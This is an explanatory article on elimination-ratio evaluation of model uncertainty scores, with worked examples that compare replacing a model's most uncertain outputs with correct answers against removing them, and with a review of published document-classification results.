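# Elimination-ratio evaluation of uncertainty estimates: replacing a model's most uncertain outputs with the truth

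## Uncertainty scores and what is asked of them

Elimination-ratio evaluation tests the uncertainty scores that machine-learning models attach to their outputs. It is used when people can check some of a model's outputs but not all of them. Suppose a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, has sorted 1,000 documents by subject and misplaced 200 of them. Nobody knows which 200, and the one available reviewer has time to check 100 documents. A random 100 would contain about 20 errors, while the best possible 100 would all be errors. An uncertainty score is a number attached to one output, higher when the model is less sure of it. Here, the scores are meant to help the reviewer choose 100 documents with as many errors as possible.

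Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification*, asked what share of documents must go to human experts to raise overall accuracy above 90% when the model alone is right 70% of the time. They argued that the order of the scores matters more than their values. An expert with limited hours starts with the most uncertain document and works down, so it makes no difference whether that document scores 0.9 or 9. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, consider the same arrangement with current language models, at a company helpdesk that receives thousands of queries a day and has only a few people to review the automatic replies.

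Many papers instead report confidence, which is higher when the model is more sure. Subtracting a confidence between 0 and 1 from 1 turns it into an uncertainty score.

### Where the scores come from

The easiest uncertainty score to compute uses the probability that the model has already assigned to its chosen answer. A classifier typically computes a probability for every category and outputs the most probable one, so one minus that category's probability is an uncertainty score. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for each. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) assembles a collection of uncertainty scores for text, the simplest of which is one minus the product of the token probabilities. For example, an answer of five tokens,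 each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.59 and so an uncertainty score of about 0.41.

A common alternative to the top probability is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all the options. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, showed that the two measures always rank outputs in the same order when there are two options, but may not when there are three or more. For example, suppose one output has probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 over three categories, and another has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first is more uncertain by top probability, but the second is more uncertain by entropy (0.95 against 0.69). The choice of measure would therefore change which document a reviewer with time for only one would read.

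Another approach is to run the model several times on the same input and see whether the answers agree. A trained classifier normally gives the same result every time, so Zhang and colleagues added randomness through dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. They counted each run as a vote for a category, discarded the rarest categories as noise when there were more than ten, converted the remaining counts to frequencies and calculated the entropy. Unanimous votes give a score of 0, and an even split between two categories gives 0.69. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 130 papers on medical images, in which dropout accounted for nearly 45% of the scoring methods.

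Language models usually need no such device, because they generate text partly at random. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured agreement as the share of samples that match the most common answer. If six of eight samples agree, confidence is 0.75 and uncertainty is 0.25. The drawback is the extra computation, since every sample is another full run and a reasoning model writes out long working before each answer.

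The last common source is the model's own stated confidence, a number the user asks for along with the answer. This takes a single run and works with commercial models that return only text. But the numbers tend to be high and to repeat. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten answers per question from each of three small open models and found that most of the stated confidences fell on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones. Fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. If 400 of the 1,000 documents share the same score, the reviewer cannot use it to decide which of the 400 to open first.

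Uncertainty scores can also come from other sources, such as separate models trained to predict whether an answer is right. No single source is best for every task. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, tested twelve scores on one Llama model. Stated confidence did best on multiple-choice questions built around popular misconceptions but was among the worst on open trivia questions, where scores that compared the meanings of repeated answers did best. On a harder set of factual questions, the order reversed again. Anyone using a score on a new task therefore has to test it on that task.

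### Ranking ability and calibration

Ranking ability, which many papers call discrimination, is how well the scores place wrong outputs above right ones. For example, a student who marks the exam answers they doubt has good ranking ability if most of the marked answers are wrong. The student doesn't need to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. For example, it should rain on about four in five of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. One dry day among them does not show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated. Brom describes calibration as a property of groups of predictions that has no bearing on any single answer.

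The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 480 are right, and 400 answers at 60% confidence, of which 240 are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.10, the second has no gap, and the error is 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06. The result depends partly on how the evaluator draws the bins, and Brom notes that bins with few answers raise it.

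A model's confidence can far exceed its accuracy. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes results for Laya, an open model that picks among options supplied by the user. Laya assigned an average probability of 0.716 to the answers it picked, but only 9.6% of them were correct.

The reviewer who can check only 100 answers mainly needs uncertainty scores that rank the answers well. Calibration matters when someone has to decide how many checks are worth paying for. For the simplest case, Brom's rule is to accept an answer without review when its confidence exceeds 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). If an error costs twenty times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.95. The rule minimizes expected cost only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time.

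Calibration also requires scores that can be interpreted as probabilities, and many scores, such as an entropy of 1.2, cannot. Vashurin and colleagues therefore treat raw scores as good for ranking outputs but confusing to the people reading them, and they fit a conversion to a 0-to-1 scale on separate data.

### Why there is no answer key for uncertainty

Uncertainty scores can't be compared directly with correct scores, because a labelled dataset records the right answer to each item but not the right amount of uncertainty. When a model gives a wrong answer with 70% confidence, the label shows that the answer was wrong but not whether 70% was too high, since three in ten answers given with 70% confidence should be wrong. Lambert and colleagues and *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023) describe this gap in their field, and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language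 Processing* (2024) describes it for text.

Items that several people have labelled are a partial exception. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) uses satellite images that ten remote-sensing experts labelled independently, so the labels show how far the experts disagreed on each image. Lambert and colleagues doubt that such disagreement can be treated as the true uncertainty, at least when experts outline tumours and other structures on scans, because the differences partly reflect experience and drawing habits. Disagreement also measures only how ambiguous an item is to people, whereas an uncertainty score should rise as well when an image is of a kind missing from the model's training data, even if all ten experts agree on it.

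Evaluators therefore assess uncertainty scores indirectly. Some test what the scores predict, chiefly whether an answer is right, using measures such as calibration error. Others measure the benefit of acting on the scores, for instance by discarding doubtful outputs or passing them to a person. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) found the field's evaluation protocols inconsistent and proposed judging scores by five such practical tasks. In its binary classification experiment, the model's plain probability was a robust baseline for the error-related tasks.

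Indirect tests can mislead. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* reports a language model whose uncertainty tracked its errors closely because its training had failed to converge properly. The model did well on that measure but was not good enough to use. The thesis recommends looking at several measures together.

### AUROC

The standard measure of ranking ability is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of wrong outputs that score above a cut-off against the share of right outputs that do, for every cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Papers that use confidence instead of uncertainty reverse the comparison and get the same number. A value of 1 means that every wrong output scores higher than every right one, and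 random scores would give 0.5. Below 0.5, right outputs tend to have higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones.

Four outputs are enough to calculate it.

| Output | Uncertainty score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.6 | right |
| C | 0.4 | wrong |
| D | 0.1 | right |

Pairing each wrong output (A and C) with each right one (B and D) gives four pairs. The wrong output has the higher uncertainty score in three of them (A and B, A and D, C and D) but not in the fourth (C and B), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Halving all four scores would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order. For the same reason, AUROC does not measure calibration.

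The treatment of ties matters when the scores are stated confidences. Brom counts a tied pair as half. The formula in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), read literally, counts it as zero, because it gives credit only when one score is strictly higher. If a model states 95% confidence in everything, Brom's rule yields 0.5, which correctly describes a useless ranking, while the strict formula yields 0.

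On one set of 1,953 responses, Hayes and colleagues obtained scores of 0.566 from response length alone, 0.610 from the models' stated confidence, and 0.863 from a separate model they trained to predict correctness. Del and colleagues tested three reasoning models on mathematics. Stated confidence from one run averaged 0.713 and agreement between two runs averaged 0.706, but an equal mix of the two signals over two runs reached 0.842, so each evidently catches errors that the other misses.

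Such comparisons are safest between scores for the same outputs. Each model makes its own mistakes, as Lambert and colleagues point out, and one model's errors may be easier to spot than another's. AUROC also requires enough mistakes. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports an AUROC only where a model had at least five right and five wrong answers, and on one of its question sets GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few errors to qualify.

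For the reviewer with 1,000 documents, AUROC is still a rather indirect measure of how much checking will help. With 200 wrong labels and 800 right ones, it weighs 160,000 pairs equally, including pairs far down the list that the reviewer will never reach. Two scores with the same AUROC can put different numbers of errors into the first 100 documents. An AUROC of 0.8 also does not by itself give the accuracy after checking, which is what Zhang and colleagues wanted to know. Elimination-ratio evaluation tests the ranking by simulating what the reviewer does. It replaces the most uncertain share of the outputs with correct answers and measures how far the total score rises.

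## How the test works, step by step

Elimination-ratio evaluation needs a labelled test set that the model wasn't trained on. The model answers every input once, and each answer gets an uncertainty score. The labels then serve as a reviewer's corrections, so nobody has to review the answers. *Did You Mean...?* (2023), a paper on software that turns plain-English requests into executable programs, used recorded answers to simulate an annotator who is always right, because the researchers had no expert annotators.

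The elimination ratio, written r, is the share of outputs, taken from the most uncertain end, that the evaluator replaces with correct answers. For a test set of n outputs, the procedure is:

1. Score every output against its correct answer. In classification a right output scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the average is the accuracy.
2. Sort the outputs from most to least uncertain. The correct answers play no part in the sorting.
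3. Choose an elimination ratio r.
4. Replace the first r × n outputs in the sorted list with the correct answers.
5. Score the whole set again, all n outputs, including the replacements.
6. Subtract the starting score. The difference is the gain at that ratio.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for other ratios, starting each time from the model's original outputs.

Step 5 treats the model and the reviewer as one system. Konuk and colleagues (2024) argue for judging diagnostic software this way because an evaluation that lets the model abstain on doubtful cases leaves out what happens afterwards, when a hospital still has to diagnose those patients.

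### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has sorted ten documents by subject. The table lists them from most to least uncertain.

| Position | Uncertainty score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.88 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.79 | right |
| 4 | 0.71 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.56 | right |
| 6 | 0.43 | right |
| 7 | 0.37 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.22 | right |
| 9 | 0.15 | right |
| 10 | 0.06 | right |

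Six of the ten outputs are right, so the starting accuracy is 0.6. At an elimination ratio of 10%, the evaluator replaces the first output, which was wrong, and the accuracy rises to 0.7. At 20%, the evaluator also replaces the second output, which was wrong too, and the accuracy rises to 0.8. The third output was already right, so replacing it at 30% leaves the accuracy at 0.8. The fourth was wrong, so replacing it at 40% raises the accuracy to 0.9. The fifth was right, so the accuracy is still 0.9 at 50%.

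Replacing an output raises accuracy only if the output was wrong, so the gain in accuracy at ratio r is the number of errors among the first r × n outputs, divided by n. At 40%, the evaluator has replaced four of the ten outputs, three of which were wrong, so the gain is 3/10, or 0.3. The evaluator can therefore compute the gain at every ratio in one pass down the sorted list by keeping a running count of errors.

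If the reviewer corrects the 100 most uncertain of the 1,000 documents, and 60 of the 200 errors are among them, accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

### Random order and perfect order

A gain of 0.3 is hard to judge alone, because replacing outputs with correct answers helps even when the uncertainty scores are useless. Evaluators therefore compare it with the gains from replacing outputs in two other orders.

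In the random-order baseline, the evaluator replaces outputs at random. On average, a random 10% of the outputs contains 10% of the errors, so replacing a fraction r of the outputs raises accuracy by an average of r × (1 − starting accuracy). In the example, that is 0.04 for every 10% of the outputs replaced.

The upper limit is perfect order, in which the evaluator replaces the worst outputs first. In classification, this means replacing every wrong output before any right one. Accuracy then rises by the elimination ratio r until r equals the starting error rate, when no errors remain. No reviewer could follow this order in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answers.

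| Elimination ratio | Uncertainty order | Random order (average) | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.0 |

In the example, the uncertainty scores do as well as any scores could when up to 20% of outputs are replaced. At 30%, they fall 0.1 short of a perfect ordering because the third-ranked output is correct while two errors are ranked lower.

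The random-order figures are averages over many shuffles, and a single shuffle can differ widely from the average. With ten outputs, two picked at random are both wrong with probability 4/10 × 3/9, so useless scores would match the example's 0.8 at a ratio of 20% about 13% of the time. Chance has less effect in larger test sets. In a random 100 of the 1,000 documents, the number of errors averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 3.8, so accuracy after replacement would usually fall between 0.81 and 0.83. Random replacement would almost never produce the 0.86 that results from finding 60 errors.

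### Reading the curve

Plotting the score against the elimination ratio gives a curve. In the example, it starts at 0.6 and reaches 1.0 at 70%, when the evaluator replaces the last error. The curves for random order and perfect order start and end at the same points, because replacing nothing leaves the model's own accuracy and replacing everything makes every answer correct. The curves can therefore differ only between those points. If the score is accuracy, no curve can fall, because replacing an output with the correct answer never lowers it.

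The slope of the curve at any point is the error rate among the outputs being replaced there. In the example, the curve rises by 0.2 between 0% and 20%, a slope of 1, because both outputs replaced were wrong. Between 20% and 50% it rises by 0.1, a slope of one third, because one of the three outputs replaced was wrong. Where the curve is flat, the reviewing effort went to outputs that were already right.

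Random order has a constant average slope equal to the model's overall error rate, here 0.4. The gap between the uncertainty curve and the random line widens where the curve is steeper than this and narrows where it is shallower. Where the slope is below 0.4, a reviewer finds errors more slowly than by picking documents at random from the whole set. This must happen somewhere, because a good ranking puts most of the errors early in the list, and it doesn't make that earlier part less useful.

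Readers can also start from a target accuracy on the vertical axis and read across to the curve to find what share of the documents needs checking. To reach 0.9 in the example, the reviewer must check 40% of the documents in uncertainty order. Perfect order would require 30%, and random order would require 75% on average, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. For planning staff time, the reduction from 75% to 40% is probably more useful to know than the accuracy gain at any one ratio.

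A curve below the random line means the uncertainty scores tend to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. Reversing the example's list puts the errors at positions 4, 7, 9 and 10. The accuracy at ratios of 10% to 50% then becomes 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, below random order at every point. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), Malinin and Gales call such estimates "perverse". The first thing to check is whether somebody sorted the outputs by confidence instead of uncertainty, which reverses the list. If the sorting is correct and the test set is large, the model really tends to be surer of its mistakes than of its right answers.

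The curve also distinguishes between rankings that have the same AUROC. The example has 24 pairs of a wrong and a right output, and 20 are correctly ordered, so its AUROC is 0.83. A list with its errors at positions 2, 3, 4 and 5 also has 20 correctly ordered pairs, and so the same AUROC. But its accuracy after replacing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the outputs is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. A reviewer with time for one document finds an error with the first list but not with the second. A reviewer with time for five finds three errors with the first list and all four with the second.

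Many papers plot the error rate instead of accuracy, so their curves slope downwards and a lower curve means a better ranking. In the example, the error rate would fall from 0.4 to 0.1 at a ratio of 50%. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses the error rate so that lower is better, as it is for the paper's other measure.

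### Outputs that are partly right

The procedure also works when outputs can be partly right. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing an output that scored 0.3 with the truth adds 0.7 to the total. The gain is the sum of these increases divided by n.

In *MADE* (2026), a benchmark built from reports of medical device problems, models attach several labels to each report. The benchmark scores each output by the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels shared by the output and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either. If the model picks labels A and B and the correct labels are B and C, the score is 1/3. Sorting the outputs by this score, lowest first, gives the perfect order.

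Haas and Hüllermeier work with categories that have a natural order, such as credit ratings from poor to excellent. One of their measures is the mean absolute error, the average number of steps between the model's category and the correct one. If two borrowers should both be rated poor, but the model rates one excellent and the other fair, the first rating is four steps off and the second is one step off. Plain accuracy counts each as one mistake, but replacing the first reduces the total absolute error four times as much, so a perfect ordering would put it first.

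With partial credit, the gap between random order and perfect order depends on how the errors are spread across the outputs. If ten outputs each score 0.6, their average is the same as in the worked example, but replacing any one of them improves the average by the same amount, so the order doesn't matter. At a ratio of 40%, random order and perfect order both give 0.76, whereas perfect order in the worked example gives 1.0.

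Malinin and Gales saw both situations when they tested speech recognition and machine translation. They scored transcripts by word error rate, the share of words a transcript gets wrong, and translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On recordings of people reading books aloud, between 55% and 75% of the transcripts had a word error rate of 10% or less, and a few had far higher rates. Replacing those few removed much of the total error, so perfect order was far better than random. The translation scores were spread over the whole range, with very few perfect translations, so perfect order was not much better than random. On recordings of meetings, the speech model's errors were also spread more evenly, and the perfect-order curve looked like the one for translation. They concluded that the shape of the curve depends on the distribution of errors rather than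 on the task.

Some scores are not averages over outputs. One is F1, which is common in classification and is calculated for one category as 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Suppose a model looking for urgent documents among ten finds three, misses two and raises two false alarms. Its F1 is 6/10, or 0.60. Correcting one miss raises this to 8/11, or 0.73, while correcting one false alarm raises it to 6/9, or 0.67. Either correction would add exactly 0.1 to accuracy. With F1, the evaluator therefore can't add up errors and has to recalculate the score from the full list at each ratio, as step 5 says. Replacing outputs in random order also may not give a straight line. Malinin and Gales state the straight line only for measures that are linear in the individual errors. For other measures, the evaluator can shuffle the outputs many times, run the procedure on each shuffle and average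 the results.

### Ties and fractional counts

Tied scores leave the order partly undecided. If outputs 2 and 3 in the example had the same uncertainty score, only one of them would fit into the first 20%. Accuracy would be 0.8 if the incorrect output came first and 0.7 if the correct one did. The fair figure is the average over random tie-breaks, which is 0.75 here.

Average accuracy over the possible tie-breaks can be calculated without simulating them. If t outputs share a score, e of them are wrong and only k fit within the ratio, the average number of errors among those k is k × e / t. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 documents share the highest uncertainty score, as can easily happen with stated confidences, and 120 of the 400 are wrong. The reviewer's 100 checks then find 30 errors on average, which raises accuracy by 0.03. The averaged curve is a straight line across a tied group, and if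 every output has the same score, the whole curve is the random-order line.

Leaving ties to the sorting program is risky because many programs keep tied items in their original file order, which may be related to the answers. If the file happened to list all the wrong outputs first, a model that gave every output the same score would get the curve of a perfect ordering.

An elimination ratio may not correspond to a whole number of outputs. For example, 10% of 1,953 outputs is 195.3, which *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a test of software that converts sentences into graphs of their meaning, rounds down to 195. With n outputs, the choice of rounding changes accuracy by at most 1/n. This is negligible for thousands of outputs but not for ten, where a ratio of 5% rounds down to replacing none. Rounding down in code can also give the wrong count, because ordinary computer arithmetic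 makes 0.29 × 100 very slightly less than 29, so the program replaces 28 outputs. It is safer to choose whole numbers of outputs and calculate the ratios from them.

### Ratios and thresholds

The test sorts a finished list, but a working system usually receives its inputs one at a time, so it cannot rank them first. It can use a threshold instead. *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (2022) defines a "moderated classifier" that keeps the model's answer when the uncertainty score is at or below the threshold and otherwise asks a person, whose decision counts as correct. On a fixed test set, this is the same calculation as replacement. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 sends five outputs to the reviewer, as a ratio of 50% does.

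When new documents arrive, a ratio of 50% sends five in every ten to the reviewer, whatever their scores, while a threshold of 0.5 might send two of the next ten, or eight. A threshold also cannot split documents with the same score, so if 400 are tied, the reviewer gets all of them or none. An evaluator who wants to know what a fixed number of reviewing hours will achieve should use ratios.

Another reason *Did You Mean...?* used a threshold is that its tokens couldn't be sorted by confidence in advance. Its model writes a program one token at a time, and the simulated annotator corrected tokens where the model's confidence was low. The model then continued from the corrected text, so one replacement could change every later token and the model's confidence in it. The standard test avoids this problem because it replaces whole outputs, which don't affect one another.

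### Origin and names

The method has roots in two lines of work. One began when Zhang and colleagues asked about getting from 70% accuracy to above 90% with experts' help. If the experts' answers replace the model's, the experts must take 20% of the documents to reach 90% when the ranking puts every wrong output first, and about 67% (0.2/0.3) when the order is random. With scores that are better than chance but imperfect, the share should fall between the two.

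Zhang and colleagues called this share the "uncertainty ratio". They set aside the r × n most uncertain documents and assumed that experts would label them with 100% accuracy, but they reported results only for the remaining documents. In *Towards More Accurate Uncertainty Estimation In Text Classification* (2020), He, Zhang and colleagues renamed it the "eliminated ratio", although the headings of their results tables still use "uncertainty ratio". Under their definition, the evaluator removes the r × q most uncertain samples from a test set of q samples and calculates the score on the rest.

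The idea of replacing outputs comes more directly from the other line of work. Malinin and Gales describe a "rejection curve" in which an oracle (a source of correct answers, such as a human expert) answers the inputs that the model rejects. They credit the approach to earlier papers by Malinin and co-authors (2017) and Malinin (2019). This is the curve described above, with error on the vertical axis, and the number that summarizes it is usually called the prediction rejection ratio.

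Usage has since changed, and readers can't tell from either name which calculation a paper performed. He and colleagues used "eliminated" to mean removed, but "elimination" can also describe replacement. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* cites the 2017 work for its prediction rejection ratio but removes the uncertain outputs and averages over the rest. A reader can often identify the method from the random-order line. Haas and Hüllermeier explain that this line slopes when an oracle answers the rejected items and is flat when those items are simply dropped.

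## Replacing outputs compared with removing them

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much experts could help, but they used removal, as did He and colleagues. Removal averages over only the outputs left after elimination, so the divisor shrinks as the elimination ratio grows. With replacement, the divisor is always the size of the whole test set.

In the worked example of ten documents, where outputs 1, 2, 4 and 7 are wrong, replacing outputs and removing them give different results at every ratio above zero.

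| Elimination ratio | Outputs left | Right outputs among them | Removal score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 9 | 6 | 0.667 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | 0.750 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 7 | 5 | 0.714 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 6 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.9 |

The removal score falls at 30% and again at 50%. In both cases the next output deleted was right, and deleting a right output lowers the average of the rest, while replacing it leaves the score unchanged. The removal score rises only when the error rate is higher among the newly deleted outputs than in the set they came from, so even a good ranking can produce a removal curve with dips.

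### Converting one score into the other

A simple formula links the two scores whenever the score is an average over outputs and a correct answer counts as 1. After elimination, (1 − r) × n of the model's outputs are left. Their average is the removal score, so their total is (1 − r) × n × removal score. Replacement adds r × n correct answers worth 1 each. Dividing the sum by n gives:

replacement score = r + (1 − r) × removal score

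At 30% in the example, the replacement score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.714 = 0.8. Rearranging the formula gives the removal score as (replacement score − r) / (1 − r). The formula works for partial-credit scores such as the Jaccard index as well as for accuracy. For an error measure, where a correct answer counts as 0, the first term disappears and the replacement error is (1 − r) times the removal error.

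The formula also explains why the random-order line is flat for removal but slopes upward for replacement. Even if the removal score stays constant, the replacement score rises with r. Any rise in a removal curve beyond chance is therefore due to the ranking, while a rise in a replacement curve is partly due to the reviewer replacing outputs with the truth.

At any single ratio, the two calculations rank models in the same order, because a higher removal score always converts to a higher replacement score. However, the differences between models are smaller with replacement. At a ratio of 40%, a lead of 0.10 in removal score becomes 0.06 in replacement score. A paper that reports removal will therefore tend to show wider gaps between methods than one that reports replacement on the same outputs.

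### What each score measures

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines two error rates for selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer. "Selective risk" is the number of errors among the answers the model keeps, divided by the number of answers it keeps. "Generalized risk" divides the same number of errors by the size of the whole test set. When accuracy is the score, the removal score is one minus the selective risk, and the replacement score is one minus the generalized risk.

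A reviewer who checks 100 of 1,000 documents and corrects 60 of the 200 errors leaves 140 errors in the other 900. The selective risk is 140/900, or 15.6%, and the generalized risk is 140/1,000, or 14%. Someone opening one of the unchecked documents needs the selective risk, because it is the chance that the document's label is wrong. The manager of the whole archive needs the generalized risk, which is the share of labels still wrong after the review. Traub and colleagues support selective risk with a medical example, in which a patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted wants to know how often accepted diagnoses are wrong.

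Traub and colleagues object to averaging selective risk over many ratios because this gives too much weight to the model's high-confidence errors. In the ten-document example, the error at position 7 lowers the removal score by a tenth when all ten outputs are present, a fifth when five are left and a quarter when four are left. It lowers the replacement score by a tenth at all of these ratios. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and on five of the six the ranking changed substantially when they averaged generalized risk instead.

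Their paper also clarifies the terminology. "Accuracy-rejection curves" normally plot the removal score, while the "error-retention curves" that they trace to Malinin and Gales plot the generalized risk, which is the error left after replacement.

### The 2019 results on document classification

Zhang and colleagues tested their scores on three public datasets: 20 Newsgroups, with about 20,000 messages spread evenly over 20 discussion groups; 50,000 IMDb film reviews, each positive or negative; and 272,630 Amazon reviews of sports and outdoor goods, with ratings from one to five. They trained on 70% of each dataset, validated on 10% and tested on the remaining 20%, which is about 4,000 documents for 20 Newsgroups.

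The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns of words. The paper's best method combined the dropout-entropy score, calculated from 100 runs per document, with metric learning. Metric learning adds a term to the training objective that pulls documents of the same category together in the network's internal representation and pushes different categories apart. The paper compared this method with several alternatives at elimination ratios of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

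For 20 Newsgroups, Zhang and colleagues reported micro-F1, which pools the hits, false alarms and misses of all the categories before calculating F1. When every document has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, because each wrong output is a false alarm for the category the model chose and a miss for the right one. Micro-F1 is then 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors + errors), or hits divided by documents, so the conversion formula applies. In the table below, the removal scores are the ones they reported for their best method, and the last two columns are calculated from those scores.

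| Elimination ratio | Removal score | Replacement score | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 10% | 0.835 | 0.852 | 0.803 |
| 20% | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.825 |
| 30% | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.847 |
| 40% | 0.944 | 0.966 | 0.869 |

At 30% elimination, the replacement score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.918 = 0.943, while replacing a random 30% would give 0.781 + 0.3 × 0.219 = 0.847 on average. Perfect experts would therefore raise accuracy by about 0.162, compared with 0.066 if they checked the same number of documents at random. The model was therefore wrong on about 54% of the eliminated documents, compared with 22% of the whole test set and 8% of the remaining documents.

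The table is a safer source than the paper's summaries. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.92 when 30% of the predictions are handed to experts. In the introduction, they report the same rise for macro-F1, a different measure, when 25% are handed over. At 30%, their table gives 0.918 for micro-F1 but only 0.904 for macro-F1. In both summaries, they also describe the experts as labelling the documents they receive, but the 0.918 score excludes those documents.

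Other results confirm that the tables report removal. One alternative method, which scores a document by its distance from the training data, has an accuracy of 0.893 on the film reviews at 10% and 0.892 at 20%, a drop that replacement cannot produce. On 20 Newsgroups, the same method's accuracy rises from 0.780 at 0% to 0.800 at 40%, far below the 0.868 that random replacement would give. As a removal score, 0.800 means that the ranking was a little better than chance.

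The choice of calculation also changes the answer to Zhang and colleagues' question about getting from 70% to above 90%. On the Amazon reviews, dropout entropy without metric learning starts at an accuracy of 0.700. The table gives 0.836 after the most uncertain 40% of reviews are removed, which suggests that sending 40% to experts is not enough. Replacing those outputs with the truth instead gives a score of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.836 = 0.902. Experts would therefore have to take roughly 40% of the reviews, compared with 20% in perfect order and 67% in random order.

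The ambiguity persisted in later work. In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) write that the earlier work had people classify the uncertain documents, with an assumed accuracy of 100%, and scored the model after removing those documents. Their own test also removes documents. They used it to compare dropout methods with the probabilities from a single ordinary run on five datasets, including the three from 2019.

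With the 2019 network design on the Amazon reviews, removing the most uncertain 40% of outputs raised accuracy from 0.698 to 0.810 when they were ranked by dropout entropy, and to 0.836 when they were ranked by the single-run probability. The accuracies after removal convert to replacement scores of 0.886 and 0.902, so only the single-run probability reaches the 90% target at that ratio. Dropout entropy was also slower to compute. On 20 Newsgroups, Holm and colleagues needed 0.013 seconds for the single run over the test set, against about 1.1 seconds for 50 dropout runs and another 12 seconds to compute the entropies.

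### The 2020 follow-up

He and colleagues used the same three datasets and split, and added Yelp reviews rated from one to five, with 130,000 test reviews for each rating. Their method, MSD, is named after its three components. "Mix-up" trains the network on blends of two documents, with the labels blended in the same proportion, to keep it from learning to be fully certain of everything. "Self-ensembling" trains two copies of the network and penalizes disagreement between them. The "distinctiveness score" raises a document's uncertainty when it lies far from every category in the training data.

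MSD1 uses mix-up alone, and MSD3 uses all three components. Both start from the reciprocal of the top probability, averaged over repeated dropout runs, rather than from entropy. He et al. compared them with the two dropout-entropy methods from 2019 at elimination ratios of 10% to 40%, mainly on a convolutional network.

They reported macro-F1 on every dataset except IMDb. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, so a category with 50 documents counts as much as one with 5,000. They chose it because they considered uncertainty scores most important for categories with few training examples, such as the sick patients in a dataset of mostly healthy people. The table shows the scores before elimination and after removing 40% of the documents.

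| Dataset | Dropout entropy | Dropout entropy with metric learning | MSD1 | MSD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.752 → 0.900 | 0.774 → 0.929 | 0.751 → 0.923 | 0.760 → 0.921 |
| IMDb (weighted F1) | 0.880 → 0.970 | 0.884 → 0.974 | 0.874 → 0.967 | 0.882 → 0.974 |
| Amazon | 0.438 → 0.428 | 0.432 → 0.418 | 0.434 → 0.472 | 0.435 → 0.550 |
| Yelp | 0.562 → 0.629 | 0.568 → 0.634 | 0.567 → 0.642 | 0.571 → 0.655 |

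MSD3 scored well above the older methods on Amazon and slightly above them on Yelp. It tied with the better older method on IMDb and scored below it on 20 Newsgroups. Oddly, on Amazon the score for dropout entropy peaked at 0.447 after 10% removal and then fell below its starting value, although each step removed the documents the model was least sure of. He and colleagues concluded that the older methods' uncertainty scores were inaccurate on this dataset.

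### Why macro-F1 fell on the Amazon reviews

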